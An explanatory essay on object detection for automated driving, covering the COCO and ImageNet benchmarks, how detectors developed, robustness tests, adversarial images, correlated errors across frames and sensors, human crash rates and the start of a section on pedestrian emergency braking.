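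For each category, the benchmark calculates average precision ten times, raising the required IoU from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The COCO score is the mean of all these results, usually multiplied by 100, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that the detector finds 60 percent of the objects. In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) report a score of 60.1 for a large version of their detector. It scores 78.5 when an IoU of 0.50 is enough, so a good part of the shortfall comes from loosely fitting boxes. The detector scores 76.2 on large objects but 43.2 on small ones, which COCO defines as those with an area of less than 32 by 32 pixels.

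The COCO score is useful for comparing detectors, but it weights every category equally, so toothbrushes count as much as people. A person in the far background also counts as much as one right in front of the camera. Because the test uses separate photographs, the score doesn't measure whether a detector that misses a pedestrian in one video frame will find the same pedestrian in the next. That matters a great deal for converting image errors into crash rates.

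Published scores usually come from COCO's validation images, which developers also use to choose between versions of their own models. Robinson and colleagues argue that recent detectors are over-tuned to COCO as a result. They retrained several detectors on RF100-VL, a set of 100 collections with quite different images and categories. On COCO, a medium-sized version of the detector D-FINE beat a version of its predecessor RT-DETR by 55.0 to 49.0. On RF100-VL it led by only 60.6 to 59.6, and RT-DETR scored slightly higher when an IoU of 0.5 was enough for a detection to count as correct. Over-tuning would explain the smaller gap, but retraining on each collection may also have reduced the differences between detectors. Roboflow, the company behind RF100-VL, also developed the top-scoring detector.

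A method that raises a benchmark score can cause harm in other applications. Developers often enlarge a training set with altered copies of its images, some upside down. Robinson and colleagues advise against using upside-down copies to train a car's person detector, because it could learn to put boxes around people's reflections in puddles.

### From face detection to DETR

In 2001, Paul Viola and Michael Jones published a face detector that was fast enough for live video. It moved a small window across the image at many positions and sizes and compared the brightness of neighbouring rectangles inside it. The area around the eyes, for instance, is usually darker than the cheeks below. To make these comparisons fast, the program first built a table whose entry for each pixel was the sum of all pixels above it and to its left. The sum over any rectangle then took just four entries, however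 large the rectangle was:

sum = (bottom right) − (top right) − (bottom left) + (top left)

A learning algorithm chose the most useful comparisons from a very large number of candidates. The program then arranged its tests in a cascade, so that a window had to pass each stage to reach the next. Suppose each of ten stages passes 99 percent of the faces and 30 percent of the other windows that reach it. The cascade then keeps 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, of the faces, but only about six in a million of the other windows. Most windows fail at the first or second stage, so they take almost no computing time. The method worked best on faces looking straight at the camera, because the rectangles had fixed positions.

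Viola and Jones chose rectangular features in advance, whereas a convolutional network learns its features. It slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the results. A filter with positive weights on the left and negative ones on the right gives a large value where a bright area lies to the left of a dark one. A 3 × 3 filter for a colour image has only 27 weights, and the network uses the same weights everywhere, so it doesn't have to learn to detect edges separately in each part of the image. Further layers apply filters to the results of earlier layers, so they can respond to more complex patterns such as wheels or faces.

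Such networks had existed for decades, but they became the standard method after AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin. The task was to assign photographs to 1,000 categories, with five guesses allowed per photograph. The National Academies put the error rate at 26 percent for traditional methods and below 3 percent for later deep networks. The best entry had an error rate of 11 percent in 2013 and 7 percent in 2014.

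An ImageNet classifier only labels a whole photograph. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces how later methods also located the objects in it. R-CNN (2014) used a separate algorithm to propose regions that might contain an object, around 2,000 per image, and then ran a network on each one. This was slow because many regions overlapped, so the network processed the same pixels repeatedly. Fast R-CNN ran the network once over the whole image and took each region's features from the shared result. In Faster R-CNN, the network also proposed the regions.

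YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", dropped the proposals and predicted all boxes and labels in one pass through the network. The first version divided the image into a 7 × 7 grid, and each cell could predict two boxes but only one category. If a person and a dog had their centres in the same cell, the detector could report only one of them. This helps explain why, according to *Cost-Efficient Multi-Scale Fovea for Semantic-Based Visual Search Attention* (2026), early versions placed boxes less accurately, especially around small or crowded objects.

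R-CNN and YOLO often produce several boxes for one object, so they need a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes other boxes with the same label that overlap it too much, and repeats the process with the remaining boxes. This can delete a correct box when two people stand close together. If their boxes have an IoU of 0.6 and the limit is 0.5, the program deletes the box with the lower score, even if the network has found both people.

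DETR (2020), short for "detection transformer", avoids this step. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids for blind people, describes how DETR combines a convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network also used in language models. DETR starts with a fixed number of "object queries", each a set of learned numbers. The transformer compares the queries with the image and with each other, then turns each query into either a labelled box or "no object".

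During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one prediction so that the total mismatch is as low as possible. Suppose prediction 1 has a mismatch of 0.2 with Anna and 0.3 with Ben, while prediction 2 has a mismatch of 0.4 with Anna and 0.9 with Ben. Pairing Anna with prediction 1, her best match, would leave prediction 2 for Ben and give a total of 1.1. The opposite pairing gives 0.7, so the algorithm chooses that. The correct answer for every unpaired prediction is "no object", so a second box on Anna increases the loss and the network learns not to produce duplicates.

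The original DETR was slow to train. According to *From White Canes to Edge AI*, Deformable DETR (2021) cut training time roughly tenfold by examining only a few points around each target, and RT-DETR (2024) was the first version to run in real time.

The two families have since borrowed from each other. YOLO26, the latest YOLO version from the company Ultralytics, has one output that learns from several boxes per object and another that learns to produce only one. In normal use it runs only the second, so it needs no clean-up step. Jocher and colleagues also report that training in earlier versions ignored some small objects, because an object smaller than the spacing of the detector's grid could have no grid point inside its box. YOLO26 ensures that such objects have at least some influence on training.

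### The best detectors of 2025 and 2026

The highest COCO score among recent systems is 66.1, from *DINOv3* (2025). DINOv3 is a 7-billion-parameter image model that Meta trained on photographs without human labels. The researchers left it unchanged and trained a much smaller detector on top of it. The resulting system scored 65.6 with one pass over each image and 66.1 when it combined passes at several resolutions. The best earlier system in their comparison had reached 66.0, and they describe COCO performance as mostly saturated.

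A model of that size is poorly suited to a device that needs an answer within milliseconds. Smaller detectors now score only a few points lower. In *GTR*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a score of 59.4 for a detector that takes about 2 milliseconds per image on a fast graphics chip.

| Detector | Source | COCO score | Time per image | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 with a DETR-type detector | *DINOv3* | 66.1 | not reported | not reported |
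| RF-DETR, 2XL | Robinson and colleagues | 60.1 | 17.2 ms | NVIDIA T4 |
| GTR, X | Feng and colleagues | 59.4 | 2.1 ms | NVIDIA RTX 4090 |
| YOLO26, x | Jocher and colleagues | 57.5 | 11.8 ms | NVIDIA T4 |

The RTX 4090 is much faster than the T4, so times on the two chips aren't directly comparable. Feng and colleagues also ran their models on DRIVE AGX Thor, a computer for cars, where the models took 2.3 to 8.8 milliseconds per image. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 12 centimetres in 8.8 milliseconds, so speed is no longer a serious obstacle, at least for the network itself.

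Even very small models do well. *Real-Time Object Detection Meets DINOv3* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 50.9 for a detector with fewer than 10 million adjustable numbers. Other detectors take an object's name as text, so they can look for categories for which nobody has drawn boxes. *VL-DINO* (2026) reports that one such detector scored 50.0 on COCO without training on COCO's examples, and 38.1 on LVIS, a benchmark with many rare categories.

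These scores apply to a particular program in a particular number format. Developers often convert a finished network from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers to make it faster. When Robinson and colleagues converted D-FINE in the straightforward way, its score fell from 55.1 to 0.5. A change to the conversion code restored it to 55.0. The medium version of YOLOv8 has a published score of 50.2 but scored 47.3 in their 16-bit test. Some earlier work had measured accuracy with the 32-bit version and speed with the 16-bit one, so the published accuracy and speed came from different programs.

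Robinson and colleagues also paused for 200 milliseconds between images to keep the chip from overheating and slowing down. The pauses make the timings repeatable, but a car's computer has to keep processing images without them.

### Who catches the errors

Phones and cameras have long used face detection to decide where to focus. They draw a box on the screen around each face they detect, so the photographer can see if a box is in the wrong place and take another picture.

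Errors in apps that identify plants and animals can take longer to notice. The iNaturalist website collects users' photographs of wildlife, and researchers have turned some of them into a benchmark. On the benchmark's 2021 edition, DINOv3 names the species correctly in 89.8 percent of photographs, so about one answer in ten is wrong. Other users of the website can correct a wrong name, and a delay usually does no harm. But one wrong answer in ten is far too many for someone who wants to eat a mushroom, and the correction may come after they have eaten it.

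Image search has a more immediate check, because the user looks through the results. On two collections of landmark photographs, DINOv3 reaches an average precision of 87.1 for Paris and 60.7 for Oxford. The score measures how high the correct photographs rank. If a wrong photograph appears near the top, the user loses only the moment it takes to look at it.

Detecting obstacles for blind people is closer to what a self-driving car must do. *From White Canes to Edge AI* describes a navigation aid that combines a DETR detector with a tiny camera and a phone app to warn of obstacles. Its users can't check the detector's output by looking. A white cane will catch many of the obstacles on the ground that the detector misses, but not a branch at head height.

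### Photographs from outside the test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested existing classifiers on 10,000 new photographs. They followed the original procedure for building ImageNet as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website and period and paying workers to check the labels. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The classifier with the best original score dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent on its first guess. With five guesses it dropped from 96 to 90 percent, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

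With this many images, random sampling could account for about one point of the drop. The newest classifiers lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, even though they had the most tuning to the old test images behind them. This suggests that years of tuning, a more plausible cause than sampling, didn't explain the drop. Each point of improvement on the old images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, the classifiers recovered almost all of their original accuracy.

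Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a statistical reason for the difference in difficulty. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the old and new images by the share of workers who agreed with the label, but with only a few workers per image, this share depends partly on luck. Suppose that 90 percent of all possible workers would accept a clear image and 60 percent an unclear one, and that ten workers look at each. An image that eight of them accept could be of either kind. If three quarters of the old images are clear but only a quarter of the new candidates are, 83 percent of the old images with eight votes are clear, compared with 35 percent of the new ones. New images chosen to match the old ones by votes would therefore be unclear more often.

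Engstrom and colleagues collected more votes, corrected for this effect, and estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points. The classifiers were therefore less fragile than the first result suggested. But a careful team had followed the original procedure and still unintentionally made a harder test, which is a reason not to read too much into a difference of a few points between tests.

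In *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues deliberately made much larger changes. They published 50,000 photographs that paid workers had taken of household objects in their own homes. An app told each worker which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera, all chosen at random. In ImageNet a chair usually stands upright in a typical place, but in ObjectNet it may lie on its side in a bathroom. Classifiers trained on ImageNet lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on the 113 categories that the two collections share. In a small preliminary test, people recognised about 95 percent of the objects.

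Because the conditions were random, it was possible to look for causes of the drop in accuracy. For one classifier, accuracy varied by about 15 percentage points with the background, 20 with the rotation and 15 with the viewpoint. Selecting only the favourable conditions restored most of the lost accuracy. However, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises Barbu and colleagues for running classifiers on whole, sometimes cluttered scenes instead of just the part of the image showing the object. Some of the drop may therefore come from uncertainty about which object to name.

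*OOWL500* (2021) reports a similar effect from viewing angle alone, with accuracy more than 50 points lower from an object's worst angle than from the front. Camera shake also reduced accuracy, which is consistent with many ImageNet photographs being sharp and well composed.

Another test, ImageNet-C, uses the same photographs but damages them. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published it in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, lost roughly half its accuracy on average. The usual score is a model's error relative to AlexNet's, which is set to 100, so lower scores are better.

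*DINOv3* compares recent models on all three tests. The researchers trained only a simple final classifier for each model, using ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Re-collected ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franca | 84.8% | 75.3% | 54.5% | 40.0 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 79.5% | 66.4% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 78.6% | 30.0 |
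| PE Core | 89.3% | 81.6% | 80.2% | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 79.0% | 19.6 |

The gap on the re-collected test set has shrunk from about 11 points to between 7 and 8 for the best models. On ObjectNet it has shrunk from over 40 points to about 9, although the comparison is rough because the ImageNet figure covers all 1,000 categories. The best models are still well below the preliminary human score of 95 percent.

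Ordinary ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to these results. DINOv3 is only about one point better than DINOv2 on ImageNet but almost 13 points better on ObjectNet. SigLIP 2 also does much better than DINOv2 on ObjectNet but worse on damaged images, so a developer who tested only for odd angles could choose a model that performs poorly in fog.

Object detectors have made similar progress. COCO-O has the same categories as COCO but shows them in six unusual settings, such as bad weather, paintings and cartoons. The detector built on DINOv3 scores 65.6 on COCO and 66.4 on COCO-O. Based on earlier detectors' results, a detector with that COCO score would be expected to score only about 30 on COCO-O, less than half as much. *DINOv3* reports the difference between the actual and expected COCO-O scores, 36.8, as the detector's "effective robustness".

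Much of the improvement probably comes from larger and more varied training collections. A chair lying on its side is no longer unusual if the training data contain thousands of them. This is real progress in recognising chairs, but it makes the tests harder to interpret, because the test images may no longer lie far outside the training data. The test images are also public. Barbu and colleagues put a thin red border around theirs so that developers could keep them out of training sets, but this works only if developers check for it. Good results on one set of unusual images also don't guarantee good results on new kinds. Robinson and colleagues note that even detectors trained on huge internet collections often do poorly on categories and types of image that are rare in those collections.

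### Deliberately altered images

Changes designed to mislead a good classifier can be too small for a person to notice, whereas random noise has to be fairly strong to mislead it. The simple spam model from the first section, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, helps to explain why. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by 0.004. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by less than 0.02. If each change has the same sign as its weight, they add up and move the sum by about 6, enough to raise the model's score from 0.05 to 0.95.

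Deep networks are more complicated, but they respond to small changes similarly enough. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate which changes to an image raise the loss, just as training calculates which changes to the weights lower it. Images altered to mislead one network often mislead others too, so keeping a network secret gives only partial protection.

Fooling a vision system by altering an object is harder than doing so by altering an image file, because the effect has to survive changes in distance, angle and light. Researchers have still misled classifiers with stickers on road signs, and person detectors with printed patterns that people carried or wore. These attacks tend to be less reliable in conditions they weren't designed for.

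The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which the developer alters images during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. This takes more computing time and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. It also protects mainly against the kinds and sizes of change that the developer used. Another defence classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and takes the most common answer. This can statistically guarantee that no change below a certain size would alter the result. But the guaranteed size is small, and running a network hundreds of times per image is difficult in a moving car. Many defences that need less computing seemed to work until other researchers designed attacks specifically against them.

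The usual versions of both methods assume small changes spread over the whole image, but a sticker completely changes a small area. Some defences against stickers cover one part of the image at a time and check whether the answer stays the same. They can work if the covered part is large enough to hide the sticker, but a covered part that large may also hide a distant pedestrian. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still lists resistance to deliberate attacks as an open problem, along with detecting small or partly hidden objects.

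## From errors per image to crashes per mile

On ImageNet, an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent, but safety engineers expect critical subsystems to have failure rates below 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The National Academies call this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". George Pappas, the engineer who chaired the committee behind their report, makes the same comparison between 95 or 97 percent accuracy and errors of 10⁻⁹, as quoted in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025).

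The accuracy figures are generous because they count a model as correct if any of its five guesses about a photograph is right. A car has to act on its first guess, and with only one guess, the best models in the previous section's comparison were still wrong about 11 percent of the time.

The two numbers also have different units. ImageNet's error rate is per photograph. The committee gives no unit for its 10⁻⁹, but engineers usually state such targets as dangerous failures per hour of operation. To compare them, we need to know how many images a car processes in an hour and how many errors it takes to cause a dangerous failure.

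### Images, miles and hours

Suppose a car drives at 30 miles an hour and its camera takes ten images a second. A mile takes two minutes, so the detector processes 1,200 images per mile and 36,000 per hour.

| Accuracy per image | Errors per mile | Errors per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 1,800 |
| 97% | 36 | 1,080 |
| 99.9% | 1.2 | 36 |
| 99.9999% | 0.0012 | 0.036 |

If every error were a dangerous failure, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour would require an error rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image. A car that met this target would make one error in about 114,000 years of continuous driving.

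A car that makes 1.2 errors a mile crashes less often than that, because many errors have no effect on the driving, such as calling a van a truck or missing somebody behind a fence. Others last for only one image, and at 30 miles an hour the car moves just 1.3 metres before the next image arrives. The dangerous error is to miss a person in the car's path in image after image, until it is too late to brake. We can't tell from the error rate per image how often that happens.

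### Ten images of one pedestrian

Let the detector have a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a pedestrian in any one image, and let the camera take ten images of the same person in one second. If the misses are independent, a miss in one image makes a miss in the next no more likely, and the probability of ten misses is

0.001¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰

If a car's detector finds a person in 99.9 percent of images, its chance of missing someone in ten images in a row depends on how correlated the misses are. If they are independent, the probability is 10⁻³⁰. Even if everyone on Earth stepped in front of such a car once a second, ten misses in a row would happen about once in four trillion years. If the misses are fully correlated, the detector finds a given person either in all ten images or in none, and the probability is 10⁻³.

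Real detectors are somewhere in between. Suppose that for 1 pedestrian in 10,000, the detector fails in every image, perhaps because of an unusual posture or dark clothing at night, and that it misses everyone else in 0.09 percent of images, independently from one image to the next. The overall miss rate is still about 0.1 percent, and only a tenth of the misses involve the pedestrians it always misses. But these people account for practically all the cases in which the detector misses someone ten times in a row, so the probability of ten misses is about 10⁻⁴.

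A faster camera wouldn't lower this probability, because the detector would miss the hard-to-detect pedestrians in a hundred images just as it would in ten. Eliminating the occasional misses wouldn't lower it either, even though accuracy per image would rise from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, which the developers could truthfully report as a tenfold reduction in errors.

The committee's gap therefore depends heavily on how correlated a detector's errors are across successive images. If a detector missed 5 percent of pedestrians per image and its errors were independent, the probability of missing the same person in seven consecutive images, or 0.7 seconds, would be 0.05⁷, about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Existing detectors would then already be good enough to find almost everyone in time.

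Most known causes of error last much longer than 0.7 seconds. The National Academies list distance, poor light, rain, fog, gaps in the training data, wrong labels and misleading clues. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, so it would probably misjudge a dog in every image that showed snow. Sensor noise changes from one image to the next, and distance changes as the car approaches, but the pedestrian's clothes and the detector's training stay the same.

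Training can also concentrate errors on particular people. It lowers the average loss, and the committee notes that it tends to do so by accepting worse results on rare cases to improve results on common ones. Suppose that 1 pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair and that the detector misses 1 percent of all pedestrians. A change that lowers the miss rate to 0.9 percent for everyone else but raises it to 50 percent for wheelchair users reduces the average to 0.95 percent, which counts as an improvement on the usual measure. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, told Frueh that machine learning researchers have generally cared about average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

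The committee's remedy is to divide the operating domain into scenarios and set a separate accuracy target for each. Developers can then give errors more weight in training for scenarios where they would do more harm, and test each scenario separately. This would expose the wheelchair problem if one of the scenarios covered wheelchair users.

### When a second sensor helps

Many automated vehicles combine cameras with radar, which uses radio waves, and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The National Academies recommend such sensors as safeguards because they can work when a camera-based detector fails. For example, lidar supplies its own light, so darkness affects it much less than a camera.

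The benefit again depends on correlation. If two sensors each miss a pedestrian with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, the probability that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each sensor misses a pedestrian with probability p = 0.001 and their misses are uncorrelated, both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. A correlation of only 0.1 raises that to about one in 10,000, making joint misses about 100 times as common.

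The sensors' misses can be correlated even if neither sensor affects the other. In the invented example below, the camera's and the lidar's misses are independent within each kind of weather, and 1 encounter in 100 happens in bad weather.

| | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good weather (99% of encounters) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Bad weather (1% of encounters) | 10% | 20% | 2% |
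| All encounters | 0.199% | 0.299% | 0.0201% |

One pedestrian in 5,000 is missed by both sensors, nearly always in bad weather. That is about 34 times the rate of one in 168,000 obtained by multiplying the two sensors' overall miss rates.

Causes other than weather can also make the camera and lidar systems fail together. The same people may label the camera images and the lidar data, and miss the same objects in both. Both detectors' training data may include too few examples of the same rare kind of road user. One program, often on one computer, also combines their results, and a fault there can make the car ignore a pedestrian whom both sensors detected.

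A maker that calls two systems independent may mean only that they have separate hardware. Multiplying their miss rates is valid only if their misses are statistically independent, which separate hardware doesn't guarantee. Confirming directly that a camera and a lidar both miss the same pedestrian no more than once in a million encounters would take about three million encounters without a joint miss. A check that needs far less data is to collect the cases the camera missed and count how many the lidar missed too. If the lidar misses 1 percent of pedestrians in general but 30 percent of those the camera missed, their misses are clearly not independent. This check can disprove independence fairly quickly, but it can't show that the sensors will remain independent in untested conditions.

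### Ten stray points in a lidar scan

Adding a few points to a lidar scan can make a detector lose an object, as an experiment on Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, showed. A lidar scan is a cloud of points, each marking a place where a laser pulse hit something. In 2018, software testers in Australia took 1,000 scans that Baidu had recorded on real roads, most with more than 100,000 points. They ran Apollo's lidar detector on each scan, added a few points at random positions outside the area where the car could drive, and ran the detector again.

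A speck of dust far from the road shouldn't make an obstacle on the road disappear. If the detector reported fewer obstacles after the change, the testers could tell something was wrong without knowing what was actually there. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It compares two outputs of the same program, so it is useful when nobody has labelled the correct answers.

| Points added | Scans with fewer detected obstacles |
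|---|---|
| 10 | 27 of 1,000 |
| 100 | 121 of 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 335 of 1,000 |

In one scan, ten extra points made a pedestrian disappear from the output. The testers later found that one extra point was enough in 24 of the 27 cases, and two were enough in the other three. Baidu's engineers confirmed that such errors could happen and suggested retraining the model with altered scans. Apollo's first processing step should have discarded points outside the driving area before they reached the neural network, so the network may not have been the only part at fault.

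The number of detected obstacles can fall because the detector lost a real one, merged two boxes, or dropped a false alarm. Comparing totals also hides cases where the detector loses a real obstacle and adds a false one, because the count stays the same.

The testers also left out Apollo's radar and the software that tracks objects from scan to scan. If a stray point makes the software miss a pedestrian in one scan and the next scan has no such point, tracking can make up for the miss, and the car may behave no differently. Heavy snow would be more serious, because it puts many stray points into every scan. The experiment measured errors in single scans using 2018 software, so it doesn't show how often an Apollo car would have hit someone. But it does show that almost identical inputs can produce different answers, which makes it hard to infer from successful tests that similar situations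 are safe.

### Human drivers and the one-in-a-billion target

Human drivers don't meet the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour either. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026), from the US road safety agency, 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. A survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) found that drivers covered an average of 31.1 miles in 60.4 minutes a day in 2024, a speed of 30.9 miles an hour. Combining the two gives

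1.10 / 100,000,000 × 30.9 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

That is one death in about 2.9 million hours, or 8,000 years of driving an hour a day. Some crashes kill more than one person, so the rate of fatal crashes is slightly lower, at roughly 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is still about 300 times the target.

Another way of calculating the death rate gives a somewhat higher figure. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) counts 41,025 deaths in 2023, and the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey 2023* (2024) estimates that Americans drove for 95 billion hours that year. That is 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The true figure for 2023 may be lower, because the survey counts fewer miles than the official statistics. Roads have also become safer since then. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports a national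 rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for January to June, which would be about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

A driverless car could therefore be 100 times safer than human drivers and still miss the target. But the target usually applies to one subsystem, while the human figure covers the driver, the car, the road and everyone else on it. Subsystems need stricter limits because their risks add up. If a car had 100 parts whose failure would kill someone, and each failed 10⁻⁹ times per hour, together they would cause 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, almost a third of the human rate.

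Human drivers also show that a low crash rate doesn't require near-perfect recognition. People failed to recognise about 5 percent of the objects in the small ObjectNet test in the previous section, yet they drive about 2.9 million hours per death, which is about 100 billion images at ten images a second. This is possible partly because a driver who can't name an object in the road can still see that something is there, slow down and look again. Other road users also get out of the way.

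### Expected harm

The step from errors to harm has four factors:

expected harm = decisions × chance of error × chance the error goes uncorrected × cost

The table applies the formula to a year of one person's email and a year of driving by one driverless car. The email error rate is the one Google claimed in 2015, and the pedestrian error rate is the chance of ten misses in a row from the example above. The other inputs are assumptions.

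| | Good email in the spam folder | Missed pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 7,300 wanted messages | 10 people in the car's path |
| Chance of error | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| Chance it goes uncorrected | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average cost | $5 | $10 million |
| Expected harm a year | about $9 | $9,000 |

The car makes far fewer decisions than the filter and has a lower error rate, but its expected harm is about 1,000 times greater. A dollar value for a death is crude, and the pedestrian, unlike the email user, didn't choose the system. The formula can still show how good the detector has to be.

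The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimates that the United States had 258.2 million drivers in 2023. With 36,640 deaths a year, that is about 0.00014 deaths per driver, or $1,400 at the same price. The imaginary car does more than six times that much harm to pedestrians alone. To reduce the pedestrian figure to a tenth of the total for human drivers, the car could make an uncorrected miss in no more than about one in 700,000 encounters. This is a more useful target for a detector's developers than 10⁻⁹, because it concerns whole encounters with pedestrians and leaves open how many of the detector's misses other safeguards correct.

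If an attentive driver corrects nine misses out of ten, the third factor is 0.1 instead of 0.9, and the expected harm falls to $1,000. But the driver's success rate has to be estimated from situations where the detector fails. Suppose nine of the ten encounters happen by day and one at night, with the rates below.

| | Chance of error | Chance the driver fails to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.00002 | 0.05 |
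| Night | 0.00082 | 0.55 |
| Average over ten encounters | 0.0001 | 0.10 |

Multiplying the averages gives $1,000 a year, but calculating each of the ten encounters separately and adding the results gives about $4,600. The driver and the detector both do badly in the dark, so the driver is a weaker fallback than you would expect from the average. This is the same problem as with the two sensors, except that a person replaces the lidar.

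### Better components or better systems

The committee wants engineers to design cars that reach the required failure rate even though their learned components can't. A component's accuracy target then depends on how much further training data would cost and how hard it would be to catch the remaining errors elsewhere in the system.

The committee has good reason to doubt that more training alone would be enough. Even on ImageNet, where deep learning was a great success, it lowered the error rate only by a factor of about nine. Error rates usually fall more slowly as the amount of data grows. If each tenfold increase in data halved the error rate, a thousandfold reduction would take about ten billion times as much data. Developers can do better by collecting examples of situations where the model fails, but they have to find those situations first.

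A system can be safer than its detector if the detector flags its uncertain outputs. Suppose a detector errs in 5 percent of images, flags 10 percent of all images as uncertain, and nine tenths of its errors are among the flagged images. Its error rate on the others is then about 0.6 percent. The car still has to respond sensibly to the 3,600 images flagged each hour. The National Academies give the example of an object 100 metres ahead that the vision system can't identify. The car should slow down and move closer. The object then fills more of the image, which can remove a cause of error that would remain in further images from the same distance. The lower speed also gives the car more time to correct a mistake and makes any collision less severe, so this response improves three of the four factors in the formula.

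This works only if the detector is less certain when it is wrong. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, warn that neural networks tend to be overconfident and can give high scores to wrong answers, especially on unfamiliar data. A better estimate of certainty comes from running the network many times with small random changes and measuring how much the answers vary. One project they describe used 128 runs per image. For a detector that needs 2.3 milliseconds per run, 128 runs in sequence would take 0.29 seconds, during which a car at 30 miles an hour travels about 4 metres.

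As a less resource-intensive alternative, Mohseni and colleagues trained a second network to predict the errors of a network that steers a car. But if both networks learn from similar data, they may fail on the same unfamiliar scenes. The National Academies raise a related problem with novelty detectors. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so a detector may miss a new kind of object that differs from known ones in some other feature.

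In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) raises the more basic objection that machine learning supplies only half of the reasoning that driving requires. She argues that it can reason from the bottom up, building a picture of the world from what the sensors measure, but not from the top down, using expectations to fill in what the sensors can't measure. Human drivers use top-down reasoning when they infer where a lane marking runs beneath a patch of snow, or stop at a stop sign half hidden by a branch.

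On this view, machine learning does well at tasks where uncertainty is low, such as staying in a clearly marked lane on a sunny day. Cummings doubts that more data can solve the rest, because each new sensor or condition would need its own large set of examples. She describes a crash between a driverless shuttle and a truck that was slowly backing up. The truck driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would. A perfect object detector wouldn't have helped, because the problem was understanding what the truck driver intended. Understanding that wouldn't have been enough either, because the shuttle couldn't drive in reverse.

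Some of her evidence is out of date. She cites a study in which classifiers failed on familiar objects in unusual positions. The best models have since closed most of that gap on the ObjectNet benchmark, apparently because of larger and more varied training collections, the remedy she doubted. But ObjectNet only tests whether a model can name an object, so this progress doesn't show that a model can work out what another driver is about to do. Large models trained on text and images also have some of the background knowledge she found missing. The National Academies, describing the field at the end of 2024, considered such models promising but still short of safety standards, because they can give false answers and engineers can't trace the reasons for them.

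Defenders of learned components reply that the whole vehicle should be judged by its crashes, since people also drive with imperfect recognition. The committee largely shares this emphasis on whole systems, and I think it is right, as long as the fallback works when the detector fails. Separate tests showing that each rarely fails don't establish that the fallback works in those cases.

The comparison with people also leaves out how widely a single error can spread. Human drivers differ in the mistakes they make, but a million cars may run the same version of a detector. If it can't recognise a new kind of scooter, all of those cars will miss it until the company changes the software. Once the company has found the cause, though, it can correct the error in every car with one update.

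## Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses an object detector in an ordinary car that a person still drives. The system brakes only if a collision is imminent and the driver hasn't braked, or hasn't braked hard enough. Pedestrian AEB brakes for people on foot as well as for vehicles ahead. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the US rule of May 2024, about 90 percent of light vehicles built in 2022 had some form of AEB.

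### From the camera to the brakes

Most systems use a camera, a radar or both. A detector searches each camera image for people and vehicles. The radar measures distance and speed but captures an object's shape only roughly.

A tracking program then links the detections from one image to the next. It predicts where each object should appear in the next image, matches the new boxes to its predictions, and updates its estimates of position and speed. Many trackers accept an object only after several detections in a row, which removes false positives that last for a single image but delays the response to real objects. At ten images a second, waiting for two more images takes 0.2 seconds, and a car at 25 miles an hour travels 2.2 metres in that time.

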